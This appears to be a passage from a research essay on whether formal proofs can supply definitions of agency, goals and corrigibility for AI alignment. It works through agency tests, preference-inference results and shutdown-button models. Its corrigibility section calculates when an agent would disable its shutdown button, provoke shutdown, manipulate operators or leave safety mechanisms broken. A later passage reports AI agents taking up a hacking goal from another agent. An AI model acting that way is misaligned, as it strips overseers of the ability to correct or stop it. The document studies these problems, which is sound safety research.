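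Finally, a prover may show that two definitions from independent sources are equivalent. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as a quite different formalism of Alonzo Church's. The closest example in the development of logical induction is weaker. Consistency in the limit and the Benford test came from different concerns, and one condition turned out to imply both, but the two aren't equivalent.

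### Theorems as a test of definitions

Kosoy's programme aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It starts from AIXI and works through AIXI's shortcomings. Its method is close to the view that proofs produce definitions. Kosoy begins with plausible assumptions and tries to build a theory on them. If the theory is rich, connects with other fields, explains things or is useful, she counts each of these as evidence that the assumptions are on the right track. She likewise treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as evidence for expected utility, not as proof that it is philosophically correct, and she doubts that such a proof could exist. She sees the amount of work that rests on expected utility, including control theory and game theory, as a stronger reason to accept it than the theorem.

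Failed theorems are also informative on this method. Learning theorists like to prove that a learner will do nearly as well as possible in every environment on some list, by limiting its total regret, the reward it loses while learning. Kosoy explains why AIXI has no such guarantee. Suppose action A leads to a reward of −1 forever and action B to +1 forever in one environment, and the rewards are swapped in another. The agent's first choice is irreversible and it has no evidence about which environment it is in, so whichever action it chooses will give the worst possible result in one of them.

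Ruling out such traps isn't enough. Imagine a terminal that gives a reward of 1 for every step after the agent enters the right password of 30 binary digits, and resets after a wrong one. The environment is simple, because about 30 bits describe it, and small, because an agent that knows the password can reach the reward in 30 steps. But a regret bound built from these two numbers, such as $30 \times 30 \times \sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, doesn't hold. After a billion steps the bound is about 28 million. There are over a billion passwords, and the agent can try only about 33 million in that many steps, so with about 97% probability it will have received no reward and its regret will be close to a billion. Bounds with other fixed powers fail in the same way once the password is long enough.

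Nobody would call an agent a poor learner just because it can't guess a 30-digit password. Kosoy concludes that these two problems lie in the conventional guarantees, not in the agent. Trying to prove a theorem therefore showed that the field's definition of learning well is wrong, without any survey of what people mean by "learning". But Kosoy's conclusion still depends on the judgment that failing to guess a password is excusable.

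In his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo observes that loose questions about whether AI has "goals" let everybody take part but are too imprecise to be tractable. Kosoy has found that there is plenty to do once the questions are precise. An update to her 2023 post states that there are still more "shovel-ready" open problems than researchers, and that the bottleneck is a shortage of competent researchers. *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to a call for applicants to her mentorship programme that was still running in January 2026. One comment on the post suggests that if AI ever automates alignment research, solving Kosoy's problems could be one of its main tasks.

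We would expect a backlog like this if proofs were scarce, at least in this part of the field. However, not every item in it is a statement awaiting proof. One of her directions is to find a new "compositional language" for describing complicated environments while keeping planning feasible. She lists several candidate starting points and thinks the answer may combine them. Someone has to propose these candidates before a prover could test them.

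### Counterexamples to plans

Demski instead uses failed arguments to find out which words need a definition at all. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a game for two researchers. Builder proposes an argument that some plan for advanced AI is safe, and Breaker looks for a case in which the assumptions hold but the outcome is bad. Builder then adds an assumption or fills in a step. Both players want a sound plan, so Breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar plans as possible.

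For example, Builder proposes teaching an AI good behaviour by rewarding it. Breaker answers that the rewards fit the intended lesson, but also the lesson "do whatever produces rewards", which an AI could follow by manipulating the people who give them. Builder suggests having people also judge hypothetical situations, including ones in which the AI tampers with its rewards. Breaker replies that the AI might then manipulate those judges. After enough rounds, the players notice that words such as "optimization", "agent" and "values" keep appearing in their arguments, and that they can't go further without defining them.

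Proofs can also reduce the number of definitions a plan needs. Demski prefers the quantilizer to Wentworth's search for True Names. A quantilizer ranks actions from a trusted source, such as the actions a human might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of choosing the best action it can find. It is therefore at most $1/q$ times as likely as the trusted source to take any particular action. If the trusted source causes a catastrophe with probability $c$, the quantilizer does so with probability at most $c/q$. If $c$ is one in a million and $q$ is 1%, the limit is one in 10,000.

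This proof works for any set of actions that people might regard as catastrophic, so nobody has to define "catastrophe". The guarantee weakens as $q$ shrinks and disappears when $q$ reaches one in a million. The quantilizer fails under strong optimization, as Demski acknowledges, but the theory defines how much optimization is too much. The information about what people care about comes from the trusted source of actions, so a human-blind prover could prove the theorem but couldn't supply the actions.

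One commenter objected that the game pushes researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", because they keep abandoning simple plans over dangers that may never arise. On this view, researchers should use experiments on trained networks to find out whether an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds comes to care about diamonds or about rewards. Demski replied that Builder can answer a counterexample with such evidence, and that the fault might lie in how Demski himself plays the game. Still, the commenter's problem would be worst with a human-blind prover playing Breaker, because it could show that a failure is consistent with Builder's assumptions but not whether the failure is likely.

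### When tractable mathematics changes the question

Adam Shimi, who came to this work from theoretical computer science, thinks the desire to prove things is itself a danger. His *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes researchers who get tired of vague discussions, rush to write down a formula, and then study it. They are relieved to be doing mathematics again and don't check carefully whether the formula fits the idea they started with. He gives himself as an example, because Wentworth pointed out that the definition in his published formal account of goal-directedness was ad hoc.

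Shimi also thinks researchers import the wrong standards from mathematics. Mathematicians admire definitions that are elegant, general and connected to advanced theory, but someone trying to capture an idea should prefer accuracy to elegance, and usually needs only graphs, probability and a little geometry. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) describes a similar tension in Carnap's requirements, since the concept that supports the most theorems may not be the one most like the original.

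Logical induction is the best example for the view that proofs produce definitions, but it is also an example of what worries Shimi. Of the 17 requirements, it fails the two that matter most to a working agent, which are to run efficiently and to concentrate on the claims relevant to a decision. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The definition that led to so many theorems describes what a reasoner approaches with unlimited time, whereas an agent has to act in a limited time.

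Shimi's remedies are mostly ways of returning to the original idea. He recommends assuming that a definition is wrong and looking for where it fails. He tested his own account of goals this way, looking for cases in which it could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. He also suggests building several toy models that contradict each other, and working from an application. In a comment, Wentworth added that he rarely expects a good definition from fewer than three applications, chosen to be as different as possible, and compared this to triangulation. Kosoy disagrees about applications. She thinks that any fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant, because an AI with a capacity that its makers don't understand is probably unsafe, so she doesn't require a separate justification for each problem.

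Garrabrant told Shimi that he keeps ideas vague until they crystallize into a final form. This seems hard to square with a history full of exact tests and algorithms, but the vagueness and the exactness applied to different things. He made his tests precise early and kept the answer open until it met all of them. Shimi's complaint is about people who fix the answer first. (He advises philosophers and social scientists to do the reverse and formalize more, since they are already suspicious enough of formulas.)

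### Could a machine search for definitions?

A machine that searched for definitions without people would need some way to score them. The obvious score, the number of theorems that hold for each definition, works badly because it favors definitions that few or no objects satisfy. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no properties, and a definition earns a point for every true statement of the form "everything of this kind has property P" or "nothing of this kind has property P". A definition that nothing satisfies earns all 200 points, because any claim about every member of an empty class is true. A definition that fits exactly one object earns 100. A useful concept with varied examples would earn far fewer, so this is another example of Goodhart's law.

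Other measures don't need a human judge either, and they are harder to satisfy by accident. The search can require a definition to have both examples and non-examples, prefer short definitions, and reward theorems that are short to state but long to prove. It can also measure how much a definition shortens everything else. If a new word replaces a phrase of 40 symbols that occurs 200 times, it saves 200 × 39 symbols, minus about 40 for the definition, or roughly 7,760. This last measure depends on which proofs are being shortened, so it reflects what mathematicians found interesting if the proofs come from a library they wrote, and whatever the machine happened to explore if the machine generated them.

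Programs have used measures like these for decades. In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR built new concepts out of old ones and ranked them by such properties. One of these concepts was a whole number that is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR also produced the conjecture that every odd number of this kind is a square. This is true, because an odd number can't be divisible by an even number, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Mathematicians had defined these numbers a few years earlier, but HR built the concept without being given their definition.

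More recent work tries to learn the measure. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), George Tsoukalas and colleagues set up an environment in which a program can define concepts, make conjectures and prove them. Earlier researchers had written measures of interestingness by hand. Here, a language model wrote and repeatedly improved small programs that score how interesting a concept is, and these scores guided the search to more of elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields than hand-written scores did. But the language model had learned from human writing, and the researchers judged success by concepts that mathematicians already had, so the experiment doesn't show that a program that hadn't learned from human writing would find the same concepts. Ota and colleagues' method used no human writing, but it scored only lemmas, not definitions.

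The history of logical induction suggests a search with a better target. People would write down an exact list of requirements and show a machine only some of them. The machine would look for a short condition that at least one object satisfies and that implies the requirements it has seen. Joining those requirements together would count as an answer, so the condition would be scored by how many of the hidden requirements it also implies. A prover could do all the checking. The logical induction criterion would score very well, since Garrabrant and colleagues aimed at two requirements and got ten more.

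People would still have to write the list, and it would contain their mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt one item on theirs, that a reasoner who knows something should also know that she knows it, because it isn't clear where the regress should stop. They could at least draw on some sixty years of work by philosophers and logicians who were all writing about the same thing, but someone writing a list for "agent" would have to decide whether an ant colony counts as one.

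## How much about people goes into a definition of agency or goals

Researchers have written several formal definitions of agency, and the leading ones don't mention people. But the researchers still had to decide which descriptions to compare, which variables to include and which results were too absurd to accept. Their knowledge of people could have influenced any of these choices.

Most of the definitions start from the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett presents in *True Believers* as a strategy for prediction. Someone using it treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. A person playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or its program, but assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules is far easier.

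Dennett contrasts two views of what such descriptions are about. On one, whether somebody has a belief is like whether they have a virus, an objective fact inside them that an observer may guess correctly. On the other, it is like whether they have style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. He wanted to keep something of both, since he thought that the patterns in behavior are real but that only someone using the intentional strategy can see them. A human-blind prover might define goals correctly if they are like viruses, but if they are like style, somebody has to say whose interpretation counts.

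The thermostat is the standard hard case. One can say it closed its switch because it wanted the room at 65 degrees and thought that closing the switch would help. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, sets a condition for taking such talk seriously. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and talk of wanting food unites these behaviours when no single chemical explanation covers exactly them. A simple thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. But Bennett adds that the unifying view has to answer to "our interests", so even this condition refers to people.

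### Which description is shorter

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. An observer starts out giving each kind of description a probability of one half, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule:

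$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all candidate goals, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all candidate rules. Candidates with shorter descriptions can get more weight in these averages, for example a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a description of $\ell$ bits.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. They favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because reaching the balloon at all was hard.

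The thermostat is "on the knife edge", since "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the setting". If both descriptions predict its behaviour perfectly, only their lengths matter. The probability of agency is 8/9 if the goal description is three bits shorter and 1/9 if it is three bits longer. Which description is shorter depends on the language the observer uses.

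Orseau and colleagues contrast this with the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Without its search program, the network only reacts to the board, much as a thermostat reacts to the temperature. But a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A network that picked chess moves similarly would also count as an agent.

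The formula doesn't refer to people, but its designers made choices that affect its results. In the grid, they allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. The formula classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, though they acknowledge the temptation to say that it wants to avoid walls. The result might have been closer if they had included that goal.

Orseau and colleagues had a harder problem with the weights. In an unrestricted programming language, a rule can say "do whatever is best for this goal", so an agent description can never be much shorter than a device description. Penalising rules for computing time removes this loophole, but agents' planning then goes unpenalised and "everything may look like an agent". They suggested compensating by counting the length of goals twice. The mathematics doesn't rule out calling everything an agent. People rejected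 that result because it didn't fit what they meant by the word, which is choice dependence. Orseau and colleagues left it to later work to test how well their verdicts match human judgement.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so it might pass as an agent, even though it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

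Their example is a mouse that can go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, this chance falls to 0.3, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left instead.

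To state this exactly, let $\tilde D$ be the mouse's decision rule and $\tilde U$ the rule that determines whether it gets the cheese in each position. The mouse is an agent with the cheese as its goal if

$$P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U = u)) \neq P(\tilde D \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde U = u'))$$

for some settings $u$ and $u'$, where "do" means that an experimenter imposes the setting while holding everything else fixed. The difference also has to disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, since otherwise the mouse is not responding to what its choice does. A further test separates ends from means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means.

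Suppose somebody rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The definition doesn't mention people, but the agent it identifies here includes the designers.

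They similarly count the training process of most learning systems as an agent, but not the trained policy, which is frozen and can't adapt. By this standard, a frozen chess network is not an agent. A chess program that searches ahead using a stored copy of the rules is a less clear case. If somebody changed how the knights move, the program would play as before until its stored rules were updated too. Whoever applies the definition has to decide whether that update gives the same program new information or creates a new program.

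Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always respond optimally. The procedure's output also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies being on the right as the mouse's goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure finds an agent when the causal model has separate variables for the rules and finds none when it doesn't, even though the two models describe essentially the same situation. The paper instead proposes a graded measure, based on how accurately one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal.

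When a robot and the person it assists share a single goal, the procedure classes all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a failure and hope to fix it. The procedure can't separate the person from the robot based on their responses, but anyone asking whether the robot accepts correction from the person has to treat them as two agents.

### Agency relative to a frame

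In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence on choices is unavoidable. They start from an earlier philosophical account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether each of these four conditions holds depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

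The boundary between a system and its surroundings can shift, as in Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. Someone has to choose causal variables to settle whether a system is the source of its actions. Someone also has to say which goals are meaningful, because some goal fits almost any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees. Whether a system adapts is also open to interpretation, since a working thermostat changes its output when the room cools but always follows the same rule.

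Abel and colleagues argue that agency is a relation between a system $S$ and a frame $F$, rather than a property of the system. In symbols, it is $A(S, F)$ rather than $A(S)$. Their argument is philosophical and includes no formula, and they leave the exact definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that several choices are possible, not that they are equally good. A car's speed also depends on a frame. This causes physicists no trouble because they have exact rules for converting between frames, but nobody has such rules for agency. One way to choose a frame, which Abel and colleagues take from Dennett, is by how much it helps to predict and explain.

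### A thermostat and a chess program

| Test for agency | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of goals helps prediction | barely | yes |
| A description by goal is shorter than one by rule | about even | yes, if the rule is long |
| It would adapt if its actions had other effects | not without its designers | a frozen network would not; a searching program would if someone updated its rules |
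| It meets four conditions relative to a frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame |

The definitions differ most clearly on the frozen chess network, which is an agent if the test is the length of its description but not if the test is whether it would adapt. Both teams agree about what the network does, so no experiment on it can settle which test is right. The choice depends on what the concept is needed for. A frozen network that had learned to disable its off switch by reflex would be as dangerous as one that planned to do so, until somebody moved the switch. Someone worried only about the switch as it is now would therefore prefer the description-length test, while someone worried about every switch the network could face would prefer the adaptation test.

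Recent papers have proposed more definitions without settling this question. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable effect on its environment, memory that lasts between interactions, planning over several steps, and goals that adapt to the environment. A thermostat fails these criteria, and on a strict reading so would a chess program, because its goal is always to win. The criteria come from recurring themes in researchers' writing, so the definition starts from how people use the word.

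*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) models agency on living beings, whose basic goal is to keep existing, and appeals to the everyday use of the word. Neither a thermostat nor a chess program maintains itself in this way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes a goal specification in its four-part definition but deliberately leaves open what it means to satisfy a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the idea of adapting to different effects and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to one another.

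One response is to stop asking which systems "are agents", as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* advises. Another is to measure agency without defining it. Levine gives the example of an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it still succeeds about half the time. This avoids defining a goal but depends on people more directly, since evaluators usually express difficulty as the time the task would take a skilled person.

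All these definitions depend on an observer's choices, but the observer needn't be human. A human-blind prover could have its own description language and its own limits on computing time. For a large chess network, the goal would probably be much shorter to describe than the list of numbers in almost any language that doesn't hide the planning inside a rule, so the prover and its users could well agree. They would be more likely to disagree about borderline cases such as the thermostat, where even unlimited observation wouldn't settle the matter because both descriptions predict the same behaviour. People may care little about thermostats, but they have practical reasons to care about borderline AI systems. If agency were a natural latent, observers would at least have a common concept to refer to. *We are confused about agency* may therefore be right that the basic concept is reasonably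 sound, even though the definitions disagree.

### Cake or salad

Even if everyone agreed that something was an agent, they might not be able to tell what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what somebody would do in every situation, but not how rational they are. They split the person into a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. All the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits belong to the planner. If the person's behaviour is $\pi$, any pair with

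$$p(R) = \pi$$

fits everything the observer could ever see.

Suppose a person always picks cake over salad. At least three readings fit.

| Reading | Value of cake | Value of salad | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of cake | 1 | 0 | takes the higher value |
| Perverse and fond of salad | −1 | 0 | takes the lower value |
| Following a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | takes cake, whatever the values |

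The person's friends might prefer a fourth reading, in which the person would rather eat salad for their health but gives in to temptation.

Watching the person on more occasions doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose they switch to salad when the cake costs three times as much. The rational reading then gives salad the higher value in that situation, the perverse reading gives it the lower one, and the rule gains an exception for that price. Each explanation can be adjusted like this to fit any behaviour, for the same reason that some utility function fits even a rock.

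This matters for an AI that orders the person's lunch. Suppose the right lunch is worth 1 to the person and the wrong one 0. If the AI orders cake, it loses 1 under the perverse reading, and if it orders salad, it loses 1 under the rational one. If it tosses a coin, it loses half on average under both. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

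### Why the false readings are so simple

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity $K$ of a reading by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Any reading that fits the behaviour also contains the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. So the behaviour can't be much more complex than the true reading:

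$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

The three false readings in the table take only a short recipe to build from the behaviour. For example, the rational one is "give 1 to whatever this program does, 0 to everything else, and take the highest". So for each of them

$$K(\text{false reading}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small in any reasonable programming language. The false readings are therefore at most slightly longer than the true one.

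False readings of a person's behaviour are probably much shorter than the true one. Suppose the behaviour takes a million bits to describe, a false reading takes 100 more, and the true reading takes 500 more because it has to record which choices were mistakes. With these invented numbers, if each extra bit halves a reading's probability, the false reading is $2^{400}$ times as probable as the true one.

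Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true reading needs many extra bits. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reading that treats this as a bias has to specify the bias's strength in each case, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable reading. But even if the shortest program for the person's behaviour consisted of their true planner and true reward function, adding a short recipe to that program would be enough to produce the false readings.

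They also show that any reading has a mirror image of similar complexity, which reverses both the reward function and the planner, as with the cake lover and the perverse salad lover. On its own, this is a weaker threat. If the two reversals add ten bits, the mirror image is about 1,000 times less probable than the original, so an observer could still favour the right one. But the mirror image could be shorter in a different language.

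The result depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the true reading was the single symbol "0", but the inventor would already have to know the true reading.

### The missing assumption

A prover that knew nothing about people could prove all this, because every step concerns functions and the lengths of programs. The proof is the same whether $\pi$ describes a person, a mouse or a machine.

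But to recover what a person wants, someone has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An example might be that people's choices when they are calm and informed reflect their wishes better than hurried ones. No observation can supply such assumptions, because every reading predicts the same observations. People manage to judge one another's wishes, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions already. (The same framework can describe an AI that overrides what a person wants, one form of manipulation.)

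Here the missing information is plainly about people, and there could be a lot of it, unlike the information needed to choose a definition of agency. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about which answer to a decision puzzle is rational, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people report about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions would be enough and that data could supply the rest, but if they are wrong, giving the prover one more axiom would not supply what is missing.

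The assumption can be much smaller when the agent is competent. Assuming that a system is good at getting what it wants rules out both the perverse reading and the fixed rule. An observer still can't tell apart two reward functions that make the same actions optimal, but testing the system in more environments removes much of that ambiguity. Kosoy's conjecture that behaviour can determine an agent's utility function under suitable conditions doesn't contradict the theorem, because those conditions supply the extra assumption the theorem requires. Assuming competence requires no facts about people, so a human-blind prover could do it, though the assumption is false of the cake eater.

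### Looking inside a machine

People can also inspect an AI system's program, not just its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what this adds. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, as she would if she wanted his money and judged by the cards, or if she wanted to flatter him by losing and judged by his confidence.

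If Alice is a program, someone can read her code. One version computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. The other computes it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. The difference is obvious, provided the variable called "chance of winning" holds her chance. If it held Bob's instead, the first program would be trying to lose. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system get their meaning.

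For a program, people can often check this by experiment. They can give Alice better cards and see whether the variable rises, or show her Bob's hand and see whether she still calls. Neither test requires knowing what people want. But a trained neural network has numbers and no variable names, so someone has to guess which pattern of numbers might represent a goal before testing it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking inside a system also requires deciding what to count. It concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

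An observer can't avoid the problem by asking a system's operators what its goal is. Levine points to a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from another AI agent rather than a person.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the goal. The readings of the cake eater all predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters to someone who wants to help the person choose better, but not to someone who only wants to predict what the person will order. With people the purpose is usually to help, but with a dangerous AI system it is usually to predict, so the theorem is less of an obstacle there. The difficulty is then predicting what the system would do in situations nobody has tested, and a preference for simple explanations may help with that.

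The readings also differ on what would happen if the system became more capable. A cake eater who got better at pursuing their goals would keep eating cake under the rational reading, but would switch to salad under the perverse one. People can test this on a chess program by letting it search twice as far ahead and checking whether it wins more often. But a large neural network may have no separate part that plans, and further training may change its goals along with its abilities. Someone still has to decide which changes count as making the same system better at getting what it wants.

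## How much about people goes into a definition of corrigibility

A definition of agency can avoid mentioning people, but this is harder for corrigibility, which concerns an AI and the people who correct it. A definition of corrigibility has to represent those people somehow, even if only as the source of a signal.

Most formal work on corrigibility builds on *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. The paper begins with an informal description. A corrigible AI at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the AI tends to repair it or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

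They then study the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They look for a utility function under which the agent

1. shuts down when somebody presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent the press,
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to press it,
4. builds sub-agents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal task.

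### A shutdown button in numbers

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions, $U_N$ for the normal task and $U_S$ for shutting down.

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down after its button is pressed at 1. The chance of a press is 0.5, and the agent can disable the button in advance, which lowers its payoff by 1. It expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables it.

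Making shutdown more valuable creates the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone yields 15, and provoking a press at a cost of 1 yields 19. An agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that people press it. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 8 and 12. If it finds a trick that costs 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. (Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would switch itself off and not harm anybody. Goldstein thinks its incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious.)

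Soares and colleagues therefore examine utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's that adjusts the reward for shutdown to match what the agent would otherwise expect to get:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ is the agent's first action. If the agent leaves the button alone, $f$ is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press gives the agent 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent still shuts down after a press, because $f$ doesn't depend on the agent's last action.

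But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and reattaching it lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent gets 9.9 if it repairs the wire and 10 if it doesn't. The same happens when the stakes are high. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the cranes obey the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that a shutdown with the cranes still swinging is worth −1,000. The correction $f$ then rises to 1,010, so the agent still gets 10 after a press and doesn't make the cranes obey, which violates the fourth requirement.

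The correction also rewards the agent for avoiding bad news. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula assigns building the arm a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails, which violates the third requirement. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow from maximizing expected utility and don't rely on any unusual theory of agents.

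A later version, causal indifference, fixes much of this. The agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its control decided whether the button is pressed (Carey and Everitt, 2023, *Human Control*). If it assumes a 0.5 chance of a press whatever it does, stoppable cranes are worth about 5 and unstoppable ones −495, so it accepts the 0.1 loss. It gains nothing by disabling the button or building the arm. According to Carey and Everitt, the remaining fault is that the agent has no incentive to properly inform the person who decides whether to press the button.

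### Why the programmers hardly matter

In all these calculations, the button is an ordinary variable. "Press" is a set of observations the agent might make, and the programmers appear only as the probability of a press after each action. Every theorem would still hold if a random device pressed the button. Someone who knew nothing about people could have proved all six theorems in the 2015 paper and discovered the arm.

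The model also includes a formal stand-in for manipulation, an action that makes the task go worse but lowers the chance of a button press. A prover could find every such action. However, Soares and colleagues point out that some of them are harmless. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new sub-agent corrigible, which might reassure the programmers. They add that many manipulative actions don't fit the description. One example is flattery that doesn't make the task go worse.

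Suppose an AI gives its operators a report, and the chance that they press the shutdown button falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the report is accurate and the AI is working well, the operators would want this. If the report hides a fault, the AI has manipulated them. The action, its cost and both probabilities can be the same in the two cases. The model includes whether somebody presses the button but not why, so it can't be used to define "do not manipulate the operators", however good the prover is.

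Even defining "shut down" takes some judgement. The model takes as given a list of final actions that count as shutting down. A program on one computer can save its state and turn off the power. On a building site, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, and taking down a half-finished structure might keep part of the agent running for days. Someone has to decide which of these counts as a safe shutdown, though that requires knowing only what harms people, not how they think.

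### Attempts that keep people out of the formula

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably satisfy all five requirements and a sixth that it adds. It then describes a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than people would like. We would expect this if definitions were the harder part of this problem, since all the proofs succeeded and the requirements still left out something people cared about.

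The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a series of theorems about why the shutdown button is a difficult problem, and a small case shows one source of the difficulty. Suppose an agent would rather make two coins than one before it shuts down. To have no stake in the button, it should be indifferent between shutting down after one coin and continuing until it has made ten. It should also be indifferent between shutting down after two coins and continuing to ten. But if indifference carries over, the agent must also be indifferent between shutting down after one coin and after two, which contradicts its preference for two.

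Thornley's proposed solution drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. A small bonus on one of two options is enough to make an indifferent person prefer it, but may not be enough for someone who has no preference. Under uncertainty, the agent rejects an option if another does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for some.

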